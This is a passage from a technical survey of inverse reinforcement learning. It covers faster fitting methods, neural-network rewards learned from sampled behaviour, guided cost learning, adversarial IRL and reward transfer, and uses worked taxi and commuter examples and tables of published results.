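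Snoswell and colleagues also fitted the 2008 model to taxi journeys in Porto, on a network of 292,604 road segments joined by 594,933 turns. A dense table for that many states would have 86 billion entries per action. But each turn leads to only one segment, so extending the sums by one step takes about 600,000 operations, and 400 steps take about 240 million. Training took about eight hours on a workstation with 24 processor cores. The model gives no probability to paths longer than the 400-segment cap, and the team had removed the few longer journeys from the data.

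### One planning step for each reward step

The 500 plans are wasteful in another way. Early in the fit the weights are far from right, and the learner finds an exact policy for a reward that it is about to discard. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, interleave the two searches instead. Each round of their single-loop algorithm has four steps:

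1. Compute the soft Q-values of the current policy under the current reward.
2. Improve the policy once, by making each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value.
3. Draw one path from the demonstrations and one from the new policy.
4. Move the reward parameters by the difference between the two paths. For a linear reward, this is the difference between their feature totals.

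The policy is always slightly out of date because it takes only one step towards the optimum before the reward changes again. Suppose each reward update shifts the correct values by δ and each planning step removes 5% of the remaining error. The error then settles at 19δ. If the learner takes smaller and smaller reward steps, both δ and the error shrink. Zeng and colleagues use this idea to keep the algorithm stable, letting the policy adapt on a faster timescale than the reward.

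The algorithm provably comes within a tolerance ε of a stationary point, where the likelihood gradient is zero, after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε², so halving the tolerance takes about four times as many rounds. If the reward is linear, the stationary point is the global optimum and gives the same weights as MCE IRL, but if the reward is a neural network, it may be worse than the global optimum.

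The theorem also assumes exact Q-values for each policy, which means solving a set of linear equations every round when the Q-values are stored in a table. On large problems, Zeng and colleagues instead run a few updates of soft actor-critic, a deep reinforcement learning method that maximises reward plus entropy, and the theorem does not cover this version. They tested the practical version on robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, then used the learned rewards to train robots in altered environments, where these rewards worked better than those from competing methods.

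*Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) addresses inferior stationary points with a single-loop algorithm for neural-network rewards. It proves global optimality only for sufficiently wide networks, and extending the proof to networks of ordinary width remains an open problem.

### Reading the demonstrator's habits from the data

Economists had the same problem earlier with their nested fixed point algorithm, which also solves the decision problem at every update. In 1993, Hotz and Miller found a way to avoid this. The learner needs the value of each next state, which depends on how the demonstrator behaves from then on. The data already show how she behaves, so the learner first estimates the probability of each action in each state by counting, and then computes the value of each state if she keeps acting with those probabilities.

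The taxi driver from the previous section earns 2 for an hour of waiting at Airport, 1 for an hour at Station and nothing while driving between them. Her discount factor is still 0.5 and her noise level is still 1. In this example, suppose the learner knows her earnings but not the weight w that she puts on them. The true value of w is 1.

The first step is to count how often she stays at each location. She stays at Airport 93% of the time and at Station 61% of the time, which gives log-odds of 2.57 and 0.43. The second step is to calculate her discounted future earnings and entropy if she keeps behaving this way. From Airport, these average 3.59 and 0.55, and from Station, 1.89 and 1.12.

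Staying at Airport brings in 2 now and keeps her at the better rank, which is worth half of 3.59 − 1.89 in future takings. It also costs her half of the difference in entropy. Doing the same at Station gives two simple formulas:

log-odds of staying at Airport = 2.85w − 0.28

log-odds of staying at Station = 0.15w + 0.28

Both match the observed log-odds at w = 1. Trying another weight takes one multiplication and one addition per rank, with no planning. With real data, each rank would be fit best by a slightly different weight, and an ordinary logistic regression would find the single weight that best fits both.

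The formulas are exact only at the true weight, because a driver with a different w would make different choices later on. This does no harm with unlimited data, since the fit then ends up at the true weight.

By Rawat and Rust's count, a learner with ten known features solves eleven sets of linear equations at the start, one for each feature and one for the entropy, and can then update the weights any number of times. The standard algorithm would have planned 500 times. A neural-network reward has no fixed list of features, so the learner must instead store a table of how often each action in each state leads to every state later on. With 10,000 states and 5 actions, that table has 500 million entries and takes up about 4 gigabytes.

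The drawback is that errors in the counts carry over into the result. States the demonstrator never visited have no counts, and rarely visited states have unreliable ones. In 2002, Aguirregabiria and Mira proposed repeating the procedure. The learner fits the weights, computes the policy they imply, uses that policy in place of the original counts, and fits the weights again. Rawat and Rust explain that repetition helps because the soft-optimal policy is at the peak of its own value function. The slope there is zero, so a small error in the probabilities hardly changes the values. If the procedure converges, it gives the same estimate as the full calculation, but convergence depends on the first estimate being close enough to the truth.

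In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021) compared the two-step method and its repeated version with MCE IRL. On a 16 by 16 grid, MCE IRL took 32 seconds and the two-step method took 2.4. On a 64 by 64 grid, MCE IRL took about three hours, 103 times as long as the two-step method, which took 104 seconds. The repeated version took 341 seconds. On a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley, with 10,000 states, the two-step method was 22 times as fast as MCE IRL and the repeated version was 7 times as fast.

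The loss of accuracy from using the faster two-step methods depended on the features. In one test, a grid had three types of cell (path, obstacle and goal) and one feature for each. MCE IRL needed only a few demonstrations, because avoiding one obstacle is evidence about all of them. The two-step methods did badly until they had more data, because they relied on estimates of the demonstrator's behaviour in each cell. In the car problem, each state had its own feature, so all three methods did poorly with few demonstrations. They became equally good at around 400. With a neural-network reward on the larger grids, Sanghvi and colleagues again found no difference in quality, with little data or with a lot.

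These results favour two-step methods when demonstrations are plentiful, or when the features don't let the learner generalise from one state to another. With few demonstrations and informative features, solving the decision problem at every update is worth the extra computation. All the problems had discrete states, and the learner knew the model of the environment or estimated it from the data.

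Rawat and Rust review two recent extensions of the approach by economists. Adusumilli and Eckardt's 2025 method needs no model of the environment. It estimates the value of the demonstrator's policy from recorded transitions using temporal differences, which adjust each state's value towards the reward received plus the value of the next state. It is less precise than the full calculation when the analyst has a correct and simple model, but it can do better when the model needs many parameters. In 2026, Oğuz and Bray avoided solving the inner planning problem by rewriting the Bellman equation in a dual form. They report speed-ups of up to three orders of magnitude, and their method also accepts neural-network rewards.

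### Starting from the demonstrator's states

The methods above save computation when the learner can calculate values. With large neural networks, the learner often has to find a good policy by trial and error in a simulator, and it spends most of its time exploring.

*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates the waste with a tree of choices. The demonstrator always takes the leftmost branch, and the current reward is high along that path and low everywhere else. An ordinary reinforcement learner isn't given this information, so it has to try every path to rule out the others. A tree with 20 levels and two branches at each has more than a million paths.

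The demonstrations show where the good states are, so *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) resets the learner to states from the demonstrator's paths. In the tree, the learner could start at the last fork on the demonstrator's path and try both branches. Once it knows which is better, it moves back one fork and does the same there. This takes 40 trials instead of a million. In general, the number of interactions grows polynomially with the length of the task, whereas exploring from the start can take exponentially many. The technique works with any inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a policy in its inner loop.

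Starting the learner from states on the demonstrator's path requires a simulator that can start from any state. Many simulators can do this, but nobody can return a real car to the middle of a skid. A learner that always starts on the demonstrator's path also gets less practice recovering from mistakes that take it off that path.

Where resets are impractical, the learner can instead stay close to the demonstrator's behaviour by being pessimistic about actions she didn't take. Even then, in the worst case, a difference of ε in the actions becomes a difference of ε/(1 − γ) in the states visited. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, a 1% difference in actions can grow to a 20% difference in states visited.

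*Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) needs no resets. Many reinforcement learners store past transitions and reuse them for training. The method adds the demonstrator's transitions to this store, so the learner can discover valuable states without having to reach them. It also uses the demonstrator's actual next action when estimating the value of her states, since the learner's own next action may still be a poor one. With these two changes, the learner matched the demonstrator's performance significantly faster on MuJoCo tasks. The method has less theoretical support than resets, and it works only with learners that can use data from another policy.

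### Searching over values instead of rewards

Planning is slow because it goes from rewards to values. Going from values to rewards is easy. If the learner has a Q-value for every action, it can calculate the soft values and rearrange the soft Bellman equation to get the reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

For the taxi driver, staying at Airport has a Q-value of 4.07, and Airport has a soft value of 4.15. With a discount factor of 0.5, the reward for staying is therefore 4.07 − 0.5 × 4.15, or about 2. Every set of Q-values has a matching reward and soft-optimal policy, so the learner can search over Q-values directly without planning.

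Inverse soft Q-learning (IQ-Learn), which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses this idea. It starts from the same objective as MCE IRL, the demonstrator's total reward minus V(s₀). Writing the reward in terms of Q leaves Q as the only unknown function, so one neural network for Q represents both the policy and the reward.

The recovered reward can be unreliable. Substituting the formula above into the objective cancels the values of successive states, as in the likelihood derivation for MCE IRL. This leaves the sum of Q(s, a) − V(s) along the demonstrator's path, which is the log-probability of her actions. The objective no longer includes the model of the environment, and unless the learner adds a further preference, such as a penalty on large rewards, it does not separate the true reward from its shaped versions.

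Zeng and colleagues accept that IQ-Learn imitates behaviour well, but they find its rewards unsuitable for a new environment because the learned Q-values depend on the environment in which the demonstrator acted and only approximately satisfy the soft Bellman equation. Rawat and Rust report a related criticism by Kang and colleagues, that IQ-Learn checks the Bellman equation only where the demonstrator went, so the data don't determine Q elsewhere. An older shortcut, soft Q imitation learning (SQIL), assigns a fixed reward of 1 to anything that matches the demonstrations and 0 to everything else, rather than learning the reward.

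A compromise is to keep the reward and the values as separate functions and fit them jointly. Rawat and Rust describe a 2024 method by Luo and Sang that maximises the log-likelihood minus a penalty proportional to the Bellman error. The learner only has to come close to satisfying the Bellman equation by the end, not at every step. In 2025, Nguyen combined a similar penalty with the repeated two-step procedure.

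A learner with no model of the environment also has trouble estimating the Bellman error. Suppose the road from Bridge takes the commuter to Office nine times in ten and otherwise leaves her at Bridge. The learner should compare its prediction with the average value of those outcomes, but each record shows only one of them. Part of the squared error therefore comes from chance, and the learner can reduce that part by wrongly assigning Office and Bridge the same value.

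GLADIUS, the 2025 method of Kang and colleagues, trains a second network to predict the average value of the next state, and uses it to subtract the part of the squared error caused by random transitions. If the networks can represent the true functions, the method's error falls in proportion to 1/T + 1/N, where T is the number of training steps and N the number of observations. Rawat and Rust describe this as the first guarantee of global convergence for a method that minimises the squared Bellman error. However, the method requires the reward of one action in each state to be known, a standard assumption in economics. Training also requires minimising an objective over one network while maximising it over the other.

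### Recovering the reward without a loop

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also derives rewards from values, but trains each part only once. It applies to continuous actions, such as choosing a speed.

The method relies on a diffusion policy, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into actions like the demonstrator's. In doing so, the network learns the score, the slope of an action's log-probability as the action changes. In the maximum-entropy model with a noise level of 1, the log-probability of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s). V(s) doesn't depend on the action, so the score is also the slope of Q with respect to the action.

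Suppose a driver's speeds on some stretch of road follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50 km/h and a standard deviation of 5. At 55 km/h, the log-probability falls at a rate of 0.2 per km/h, so Q does too. Adding up the slopes between 50 and 55 shows that Q is 0.5 lower at 55 than at 50. The learner estimates this difference directly from the demonstrations, without guessing a reward or planning.

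The method then has three stages:

1. It fits a Q-network to these slopes, with an extra condition that the demonstrator's actions score higher than slightly altered ones. From Q it estimates the soft value of each state.
2. It corrects the level of Q in each state. The slopes show that 50 km/h is better than 55 on this road, but not how good it is to be on this road at all. A third network estimates the missing offset for each state by keeping the implied rewards small and by giving states where the task has ended a value of zero.
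3. It calculates the rewards from the corrected values with the soft Bellman equation, and trains a reward network to reproduce them.

The offset in the second stage is the same free value per state that makes rewards ambiguous in theory, so the answer depends on the preference for small rewards. Leaving out the offset worsened results on the tasks that Chen and colleagues tested.

They compared the method with eight others on six simulated tasks, including mazes, a robot arm in a kitchen and a robot hand that turns a pen. The table gives running times in hours, including the time to train the diffusion policy. Its last column gives the correlation between learned and true rewards, averaged over the tasks. The next section covers adversarial IRL, which trains a network to tell the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's.

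| Method | Small maze | Kitchen | Pen | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free recovery | 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.77 |
| Adversarial IRL | 1.4 | 9.6 | 4.8 | 0.66 |
| IQ-Learn | 6.9 | 13.7 | 14.9 | 0.53 |
| Single-loop likelihood | 9.8 | 18.4 | 18.5 | 0.69 |

Loop-free recovery took 41% to 69% less time than the next-fastest method on each task, and its rewards had the highest correlation on five of the six tasks. The single-loop method was slow here despite needing little computation per update, because each update trains a policy in the simulator. But all the methods ran for the same number of steps, so the times don't show how soon each one reached a given accuracy.

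The correlations also need careful interpretation, because potential shaping lowers them. In the taxi example, the original and shaped rewards produce identical behaviour but have a correlation of only 0.52. IQ-Learn's correlation of 0.53 could therefore reflect rewards that would work well in the same environment. It gives more reason to doubt that the rewards would work in new environments.

Loop-free recovery needs many demonstrations because it learns the shape of Q only near actions that the demonstrator took. Its performance fell when Chen and colleagues gave it a half or a quarter of the data. It also needs a stored set of transitions from some simple reference policy, such as one that picks actions at random. It produces a reward but no policy, so anyone who wants to act on the reward still has to plan once.

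### What each method needs and gives up

Speed-ups reported in different papers are hard to compare because they depend heavily on how well the slower method was programmed. In 2012, Su and Judd treated the soft Bellman equation as a constraint and searched for the reward and the values together, and they claimed this was much faster than the nested fixed point algorithm. Rawat and Rust attribute the difference to the slow value iteration used inside the nested algorithm. When later researchers replaced value iteration with policy iteration, the two methods took about the same time, though the nested one was faster on large samples.

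| Method | What it needs | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Full plan at every update | A model of the environment, small enough for a table | Time |
| Reusing the previous values | The same | Nothing, but it saves only part of each plan |
| Capping path length | The same, and a sensible cap | All longer paths |
| Single-loop likelihood | A model or simulator, and small reward steps | Any assurance of the best fit with a neural-network reward |
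| Single loop with a wide network | A very wide network | The guarantee for ordinary networks |
| Two-step estimation | Good counts of the demonstrator's choices in each state, and a model | Accuracy when demonstrations are few |
| Repeated two-step estimation | The same, and a first estimate close to the truth | Some speed, and certain convergence |
| Two-step with temporal differences | Recorded transitions, but no model | Some precision when a simple model is correct |
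| Likelihood with a Bellman penalty | A flexible function for the values | An exact solution of the Bellman equation |
| GLADIUS | A known reward for one action in each state | Simple training, and correct rewards if the known one is wrong |
| Resets to the demonstrator's states | A simulator that can start anywhere | Use on most physical systems |
| Demonstrations in the learner's store | A learner that can use someone else's data | A theoretical guarantee |
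| IQ-Learn | Demonstrations and a network for Q | Rewards that carry over to new environments |
| Loop-free recovery | Continuous actions, many demonstrations and some reference behaviour | A ready-made policy, and values whose level comes from the data |

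## Neural-network rewards trained on sampled behaviour

Most of the methods so far need someone to list the features that matter to the demonstrator, and they score a path by adding up those features. A neural network can compute the reward from rawer measurements, such as the colours of nearby cells on a grid or the joint angles of a robot arm. It can also represent preferences in which one feature matters only in combination with another. The learner still updates the reward by following the likelihood gradient, which requires knowing how a soft-optimal demonstrator would behave under the current network. In 2015 researchers still computed that behaviour with an exact planner. Over the next two years they replaced the planner with sampled behaviour, which made it practical to learn rewards for robots and in physics simulators.

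### A network with an exact planner

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the weighted sum with a network and split the likelihood gradient into two factors:

∂L/∂θ = Σ over states s of [observed visits to s − expected visits to s] × ∂r(s)/∂θ

The bracket shows whether each state's reward should rise or fall to make the demonstrations more likely. Backpropagation computes the derivative, which gives the effect of a network parameter θ on that state's reward.

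Suppose a network initially gives every junction on the commuter's map a reward of zero. All three routes are then equally likely, so the model gives her a two-in-three chance of passing through Market on any morning, and the same chance for Bridge. In her six mornings she passed through Market four times and Bridge five times, so the bracketed terms are 0 for Market and 0.17 for Bridge. If raising some parameter by one unit raises Bridge's reward by 2, the gradient for that parameter is 0.33, regardless of how the parameter affects Market's reward.

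Each update solves the soft Bellman equations for the current reward, runs the resulting policy forward to compute expected visit counts, and backpropagates the difference between demonstrated and expected counts through the network. A single-layer network gives the original method, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features. The algorithm still requires a model of the environment and must solve the full planning problem at every update.

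Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the method on two artificial grids, with simulated demonstrators who followed the optimal policy but took a random action 30% of the time. They scored each learned reward by how much less true reward a policy optimized for it earned than the truly optimal policy, both on the training map and on new random maps.

Objectworld is a 32 by 32 grid scattered with coloured objects, and its features are the distances to the nearest object of each colour. The reward is positive within three cells of the first colour and two of the second, negative near the first colour alone, and zero elsewhere. The weighted-sum method could not capture this pattern, but the network and an older method based on Gaussian processes could. The older method predicts a state's reward from its similarity to a set of reference states. It needed fewer demonstrations than the network, but the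 network performed as well when given more. The network's advantage was that the time it took to compute a reward didn't depend on the number of demonstrations.

In Binaryworld each cell is blue or red, and the features are the nine colours in the surrounding 3 by 3 block. The reward is positive if exactly four cells are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. A weighted sum cannot represent this reward, because turning a fourth cell blue should raise the reward and turning a fifth blue should lower it, whereas a weight gives each cell one fixed effect. The network clearly outperformed all the other methods. The Gaussian process assumes that similar blocks have similar rewards, but in Binaryworld changing a single cell can reverse the reward. The Gaussian process was accurate on some of the blocks that appeared in the demonstrations but poor on new ones.

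Wulfmeier and colleagues also gave a deeper, convolutional network only the raw colours at each position on the map. It learned useful spatial features itself but needed more demonstrations to reach the same accuracy.

A network is no longer the best performer on Objectworld. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes the reward depend on the distance, in a curved space, between a state's features and one learned point. On a 32 by 32 Objectworld with 50 objects, this method's policies lost less reward than the network's, including on maps held out from training. After training on 18 recorded walks through a museum gallery, a version with 15 parameters also reproduced held-out walks more closely than a network with 1,601. Only four walks were held out, but one would expect a large network to struggle with only 18 walks to train on.

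### Estimating the partition function from samples

A planner is no help when nobody can say how a cup of almonds will behave as a robot tilts it. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimate the partition function from paths that the robot actually tries. (They write costs instead of rewards, which only changes the sign.)

Let R(τ) be the network's total reward for a path τ. Let q be any policy the learner can run, and let q(τ) be the probability that q produces τ. We assume for now that each action has only one possible outcome in each state.

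1. The partition function is Z = Σ exp R(τ), summed over all paths.
2. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(τ) gives Z = Σ q(τ) × [exp R(τ) / q(τ)].
3. A sum weighted by q(τ) is an average over paths drawn from q. So Z is the average of w(τ) = exp R(τ) / q(τ), and a sample of paths gives an estimate of it.
4. The same weights give the model's half of the likelihood gradient, which is Σ w(τ) ∇R(τ) / Σ w(τ) over the sampled paths.

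This technique is called importance sampling. The weights correct for the fact that q produces some paths more often than the model would.

At the commuter's fitted weight of −0.174 per minute, the exponentiated rewards of her three routes are 0.124, 0.073 and 0.043, which sum to 0.24. Suppose a sampling policy chooses each route with probability one third, and three trips sampled from it cover each route once. Dividing each exponentiated reward by one third gives sample weights of 0.37, 0.22 and 0.13. Their average is 0.24, the correct Z, and the weighted average journey is 14.0 minutes, which matches the exact two-pass calculation.

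A poor sampling policy can move the learner away from the correct weight. If q takes the 18-minute route 98% of the time and each of the others 1%, there is a 36% chance that all fifty sampled trips will be on the 18-minute route. The learner would then estimate Z at 0.044 and the expected journey at 18 minutes. Since the commuter averages 14, it would adjust the weight as if she were in more of a hurry, although the current weight is already right.

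The best choice of q makes each path's probability proportional to exp R(τ). Every weight w(τ) then equals Z, and a single path is enough to estimate it. But that distribution is the soft-optimal behaviour for the current reward, which is what the learner couldn't compute in the first place, and it moves every time the reward changes. Earlier sampling methods used a fixed q, either uniform or close to the demonstrations. Guided cost learning improves q as it goes along:

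1. Run the current policy a few times and add the paths to a growing pool.
2. Update the reward network, using the demonstrations and the whole pool.
3. Improve the policy a little, so that it earns more reward plus entropy under the new network.

Gleave and Toyer point out that the policy does not have to be optimal, because the importance weights correct for the remaining mismatch. A few steps of reinforcement learning after each reward update can be enough.

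The learner doesn't need a model of the environment either. When outcomes are random, the probability of each transition appears both in the model's formula for a path and in q(τ), so it cancels from the weights. However, guided cost learning uses the 2008 formula, which wrongly treats the demonstrator as able to influence chance outcomes in its favour. Gleave and Toyer consider the method well founded only when outcomes are deterministic.

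### Making it work on a robot

The derivation was not enough to make the method work, and Finn and colleagues added several devices.

- They put the demonstrations into the pool used to estimate Z. Otherwise the network can raise the reward of the demonstrated paths without limit while leaving the sampled ones alone, and the apparent likelihood keeps climbing. With the demonstrations in the pool, raising their reward raises Z as well.
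- The pool contains paths from every past policy, so the probability in each weight is an average over all those policies. For the demonstrations, whose policy is unknown, they fitted a normal distribution to the paths. Some earlier work had left the weights out altogether, and Finn and colleagues found that this failed to recover the right distribution even on a toy problem with a known answer.
- They penalised rewards that change abruptly along a path, and rewards that fall as a demonstration proceeds. The second penalty suits a task with an end point, such as putting a plate in a rack. It would make little sense for a robot that has to run laps.
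- They limited how far the policy could move in one update, which kept it from chasing the network's poor early guesses.

The first tests of guided cost learning used three simulated tasks in MuJoCo: steering a point around obstacles, reaching with a three-link arm, and pushing a peg into a hole 10 centimetres deep with a seven-joint arm. A policy trained on a known cost supplied 20 to 32 demonstrations. Guided cost learning solved harder tasks than two methods with a fixed sampling policy. More samples generally didn't help those methods, because the extra paths came from the same unhelpful distribution.

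Finn and colleagues then moved to a real two-armed robot. People guided its arm by hand through 25 to 30 demonstrations of placing a dish in a rack and of pouring almonds into a cup. Learning the reward was appealing because the robot had cracked a plate when using a cost function that the researchers wrote by hand for the dish task.

| Task and reward | Fixed sampling policy | Guided cost learning, policy trained together with the reward | Guided cost learning, new policy trained on the finished reward |
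|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, simpler reward without hidden layers | 0% | 0% | not tested |

In the almond-pouring task, the robot poured well when it learned the policy and the reward together for each new cup position. When it instead used the finished reward to train a policy from scratch, it succeeded only about a third of the time. Finn and colleagues explain that, on complex tasks, the learned reward tends to be accurate only near the behaviour sampled during training, and they suggest keeping the policy and discarding the reward. The policy is enough for someone who only needs the robot to pour, but this is still a serious limitation because the main reason to infer a reward is to reuse it elsewhere.

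### The connection to generative adversarial networks

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) appeared in 2014 as a way to produce realistic images. A generator produces samples, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a given sample is real. Training alternates between making the discriminator more accurate and making the generator better at producing samples that the discriminator rates as real. If x has probability p(x) in the real data and the generator produces it with probability q(x), the best possible discriminator outputs p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)). The commuter, for example, took the 12-minute route on half her mornings. If the generator takes it a third of the time, the best discriminator gives a trip on that route a 60% chance of being hers.

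An ordinary discriminator has to learn this whole ratio. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, noticed that when the generator is a policy, the learner already knows q. It can therefore put the known q into the formula and use the maximum-entropy model for p:

D(τ) = [exp R(τ) / Z] / [exp R(τ) / Z + q(τ)]

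"A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models" proves that training a generative adversarial network is equivalent to guided cost learning when the discriminator is computed from the learned reward, the generator's density and an estimate Z of the partition function. The value of Z that minimises the discriminator's loss is the importance-sampling estimate, the gradient for the reward parameters is the maximum-entropy gradient, and the generator's objective is reward plus entropy.

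Fitting a policy directly to the recorded actions is simpler than learning a reward, but it can fail in two ways. Suppose half the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. A simple policy, such as a bell curve over steering angles, fits these data best when centred straight ahead, so it drives into the obstacle. If the reward network is flexible enough to score both sides highly, a simple policy trained against it will tend to settle on one side. Errors also compound in direct copying, since a small mistake takes the imitator to states the demonstrator never visited, where further mistakes are more likely.

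The equivalence was theoretical until Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) implemented the path-level method in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and found that it barely worked. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, it scored 461, while the demonstrator scored 1,538. A discriminator that judges whole paths overfits easily and gives the policy a poor learning signal.

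### Adversarial IRL and the advantage

Fu and colleagues' own method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), judges one action at a time:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / [exp f(s, a) + π(a | s)]

Here f is a neural network and π is the learner's current policy. The discriminator D learns to distinguish the demonstrator's actions from the learner's, and the policy trains on the reward ln D − ln(1 − D). Since D / (1 − D) equals exp(f(s, a)) / π(a | s), this reward is f(s, a) − ln π(a | s). The policy therefore maximises the total of f plus its own entropy, as it would in MCE IRL with f as the reward.

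But f doesn't converge to the demonstrator's reward:

1. At the optimum the learner's policy matches the demonstrator's, so the discriminator can do no better than output ½ everywhere.
2. D = ½ means that exp f(s, a) = π(a | s).
3. So f(s, a) is the log-probability of the demonstrator's action, which for a soft-optimal demonstrator is Q(s, a) − V(s).

This quantity, the soft advantage, is the same uninformative reward, ln π, that came up among the proofs.

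For the taxi driver, f would be −0.1 for staying at Airport, −2.6 for leaving Airport, −0.5 for staying at Station and −0.9 for leaving Station. In the earlier roadworks example, a planner using f would predict that she stays at Station 61% of the time, as she did before the roadworks, instead of the correct 73%. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, this version of the reward also encouraged the learner to mimic the old policy after the environment had changed.

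A close relative, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), doesn't build the policy into its discriminator. At the optimum, its discriminator outputs ½ for every action and contains no information about the reward.

### Recovering a reward that depends only on the state

To separate the reward from the advantage, Fu and colleagues gave f a fixed structure with two networks, g and h:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

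The terms in h have the form of potential shaping. They can absorb the value of future states, which leaves g to represent the reward. The recovery theorem says that g equals the true reward up to a constant under these conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state.
- Every action has a certain outcome.
- The environment is "decomposable", meaning that links of the kind described earlier, between states that can follow the same state, connect all the states.
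- The discount factor is above zero, and training reaches the global optimum.

The proof is short:

1. At the optimum f is the soft advantage, which in this setting is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s).
2. Setting this equal to g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) and collecting terms gives g(s) − r(s) − [h(s) − V(s)] = −γ[h(s′) − V(s′)].
3. The left side depends only on s. So h − V must be the same for every state that can follow s.
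4. The links extend this equality to all states, so h − V is a single constant c. Substituting it into line 2 gives g(s) = r(s) + (1 − γ)c.

An ordinary gridworld breaks the third condition. Gleave and Toyer colour the grid like a chessboard and let every action move the agent one cell up, down, left or right. Every move then takes the agent to a cell of the other colour, so links only join cells of the same colour. Adding 1 to the reward of every white cell and subtracting 1 from every black cell has no effect on behaviour, because the agent alternates between colours whatever it does. AIRL could learn this altered reward as easily as the true one. If someone later adds a "stay" action, the altered one will reward the agent for staying on a white cell. Including the "stay" action from the beginning would have linked all the cells and prevented the problem.

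Researchers disagree about whether standard benchmarks meet the condition. Fu and colleagues state that all the environments in their experiments do, but Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether it holds for MuJoCo tasks or Atari games.

Random outcomes cause a separate problem, because two actions with different advantages can lead to the same next state, and the formula for f then gives them the same value. AIRL is also not guaranteed to meet the last condition, which is reaching a global optimum. Gleave and Toyer prove that its discriminator follows the maximum-entropy gradient if f is already a soft advantage, which need not be true at any point during training. Their proof also assumes no discounting, though people routinely apply AIRL to discounted problems.

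Fu and colleagues also prove a converse. If the true reward depends only on the state, then a learned reward that gives the right behaviour under every possible change to the environment must also depend only on the state. In their example, an agent in a home state can take one action to reach A or another to reach B, and it returns home after each visit. The true reward is 1 for visiting A and −1 for visiting B. A reward of 1 for choosing the first action and −1 for choosing the second produces the same best policy. If the two actions then swap destinations, the best policy under that reward visits B every time.

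### Transfer tests and their limits

Fu and colleagues tested transfer by changing the environment after training. Their test problem had 16 states, 4 actions, random transitions and a reward in only one state. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered that reward, and planning with it produced an optimal policy under new transitions. With a reward that depended on state and action, AIRL recovered the advantage instead, and the resulting policy was only slightly better than acting at random.

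The next test was a maze in which the gap in the wall moved from the left side to the right. Only the agent trained on the state-only AIRL reward consistently reached the goal. The rewards from the other IRL methods, and the policy copied from GAIL, led the agent back to the blocked route.

The hardest test used a reward learned from the normal Ant to train an Ant whose two front legs were shrunken and disabled. With the state-only reward, the robot learned a new gait, turning to face forwards and crawling on its hind legs. It scored 130, about 40% of the 316 it scored when trained on the true reward. The policy transferred from GAIL scored −59, and the path-level method scored −43 at best.

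These results provide less evidence about neural-network rewards than the method's reputation suggests, because in the continuous tests the reward term g was linear and only the shaping term h was a neural network. The state-only restriction also lowers performance when the environment doesn't change. On four standard tasks with 50 demonstrations each, the average scores over five runs were as follows.

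| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | −180 | 1,538 | 141 | 1,811 |
| GAIL | −226 | 1,359 | 140 | 1,643 |
| AIRL, reward on state and action | −205 | 1,239 | 139 | 1,840 |
| AIRL, reward on state only | −222 | 1,089 | 136 | 892 |
| Path-level method | −262 | 461 | −11 | −671 |

The restriction made little difference on Swimmer but halved the score on Half-Cheetah. A user therefore has to choose between a reward that fits the demonstrations best and one that might still work after the environment changes, without yet knowing whether the demonstrator's preferences concern states alone. The taxi driver's preferences depend on her actions as well as the state, since she prefers staying to leaving at both ranks.

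AIRL also has the weakness seen in the pouring task. Fu and colleagues warn in their appendix that rewards taken from the end of training are difficult to optimise from scratch. The discriminator only has to correct the current policy, so it can "forget" the errors of earlier, worse policies. They reduced this effect by also training the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds.

Later researchers tried to loosen the restrictions. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) went back to rewards that depend on both states and actions. Its shaping potential is a learned measure of empowerment, roughly how much an agent's actions influence what happens next. If the true reward depends only on the state, Fu and colleagues' converse implies that such a reward can't hold up under every change in the environment's dynamics, though it might under the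 changes that matter in practice. *oIRL* (2020) still described learned rewards as generally "heavily entangled" with the dynamics, and extended AIRL with options, which are courses of action that last several steps.

### Rewards that work because the episode ends

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot, and an episode usually ends when it falls over. In 2019 Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues observed that a learner can appear competent at Hopper without any demonstrations if it receives the same positive reward at every step and nothing after the fall. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, falling after 20 steps earns about 18 and staying up indefinitely earns 100, so the robot learns to stay up.

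Gleave and Toyer explain how this termination bias gets into IRL experiments. In theory, a finished episode continues forever in an absorbing state, which should have its own learned reward. Many programs stop adding up rewards when the episode ends, which amounts to fixing that reward at zero. If the reward network can only output positive numbers, every extra step then increases the total reward, and a task such as Hopper looks solved whatever the network has learned. If it can only output negative numbers, the agent gets a higher total by finishing as soon as possible. That suits a task where a robot has to reach a target, but it would teach the Hopper robot to fall over.

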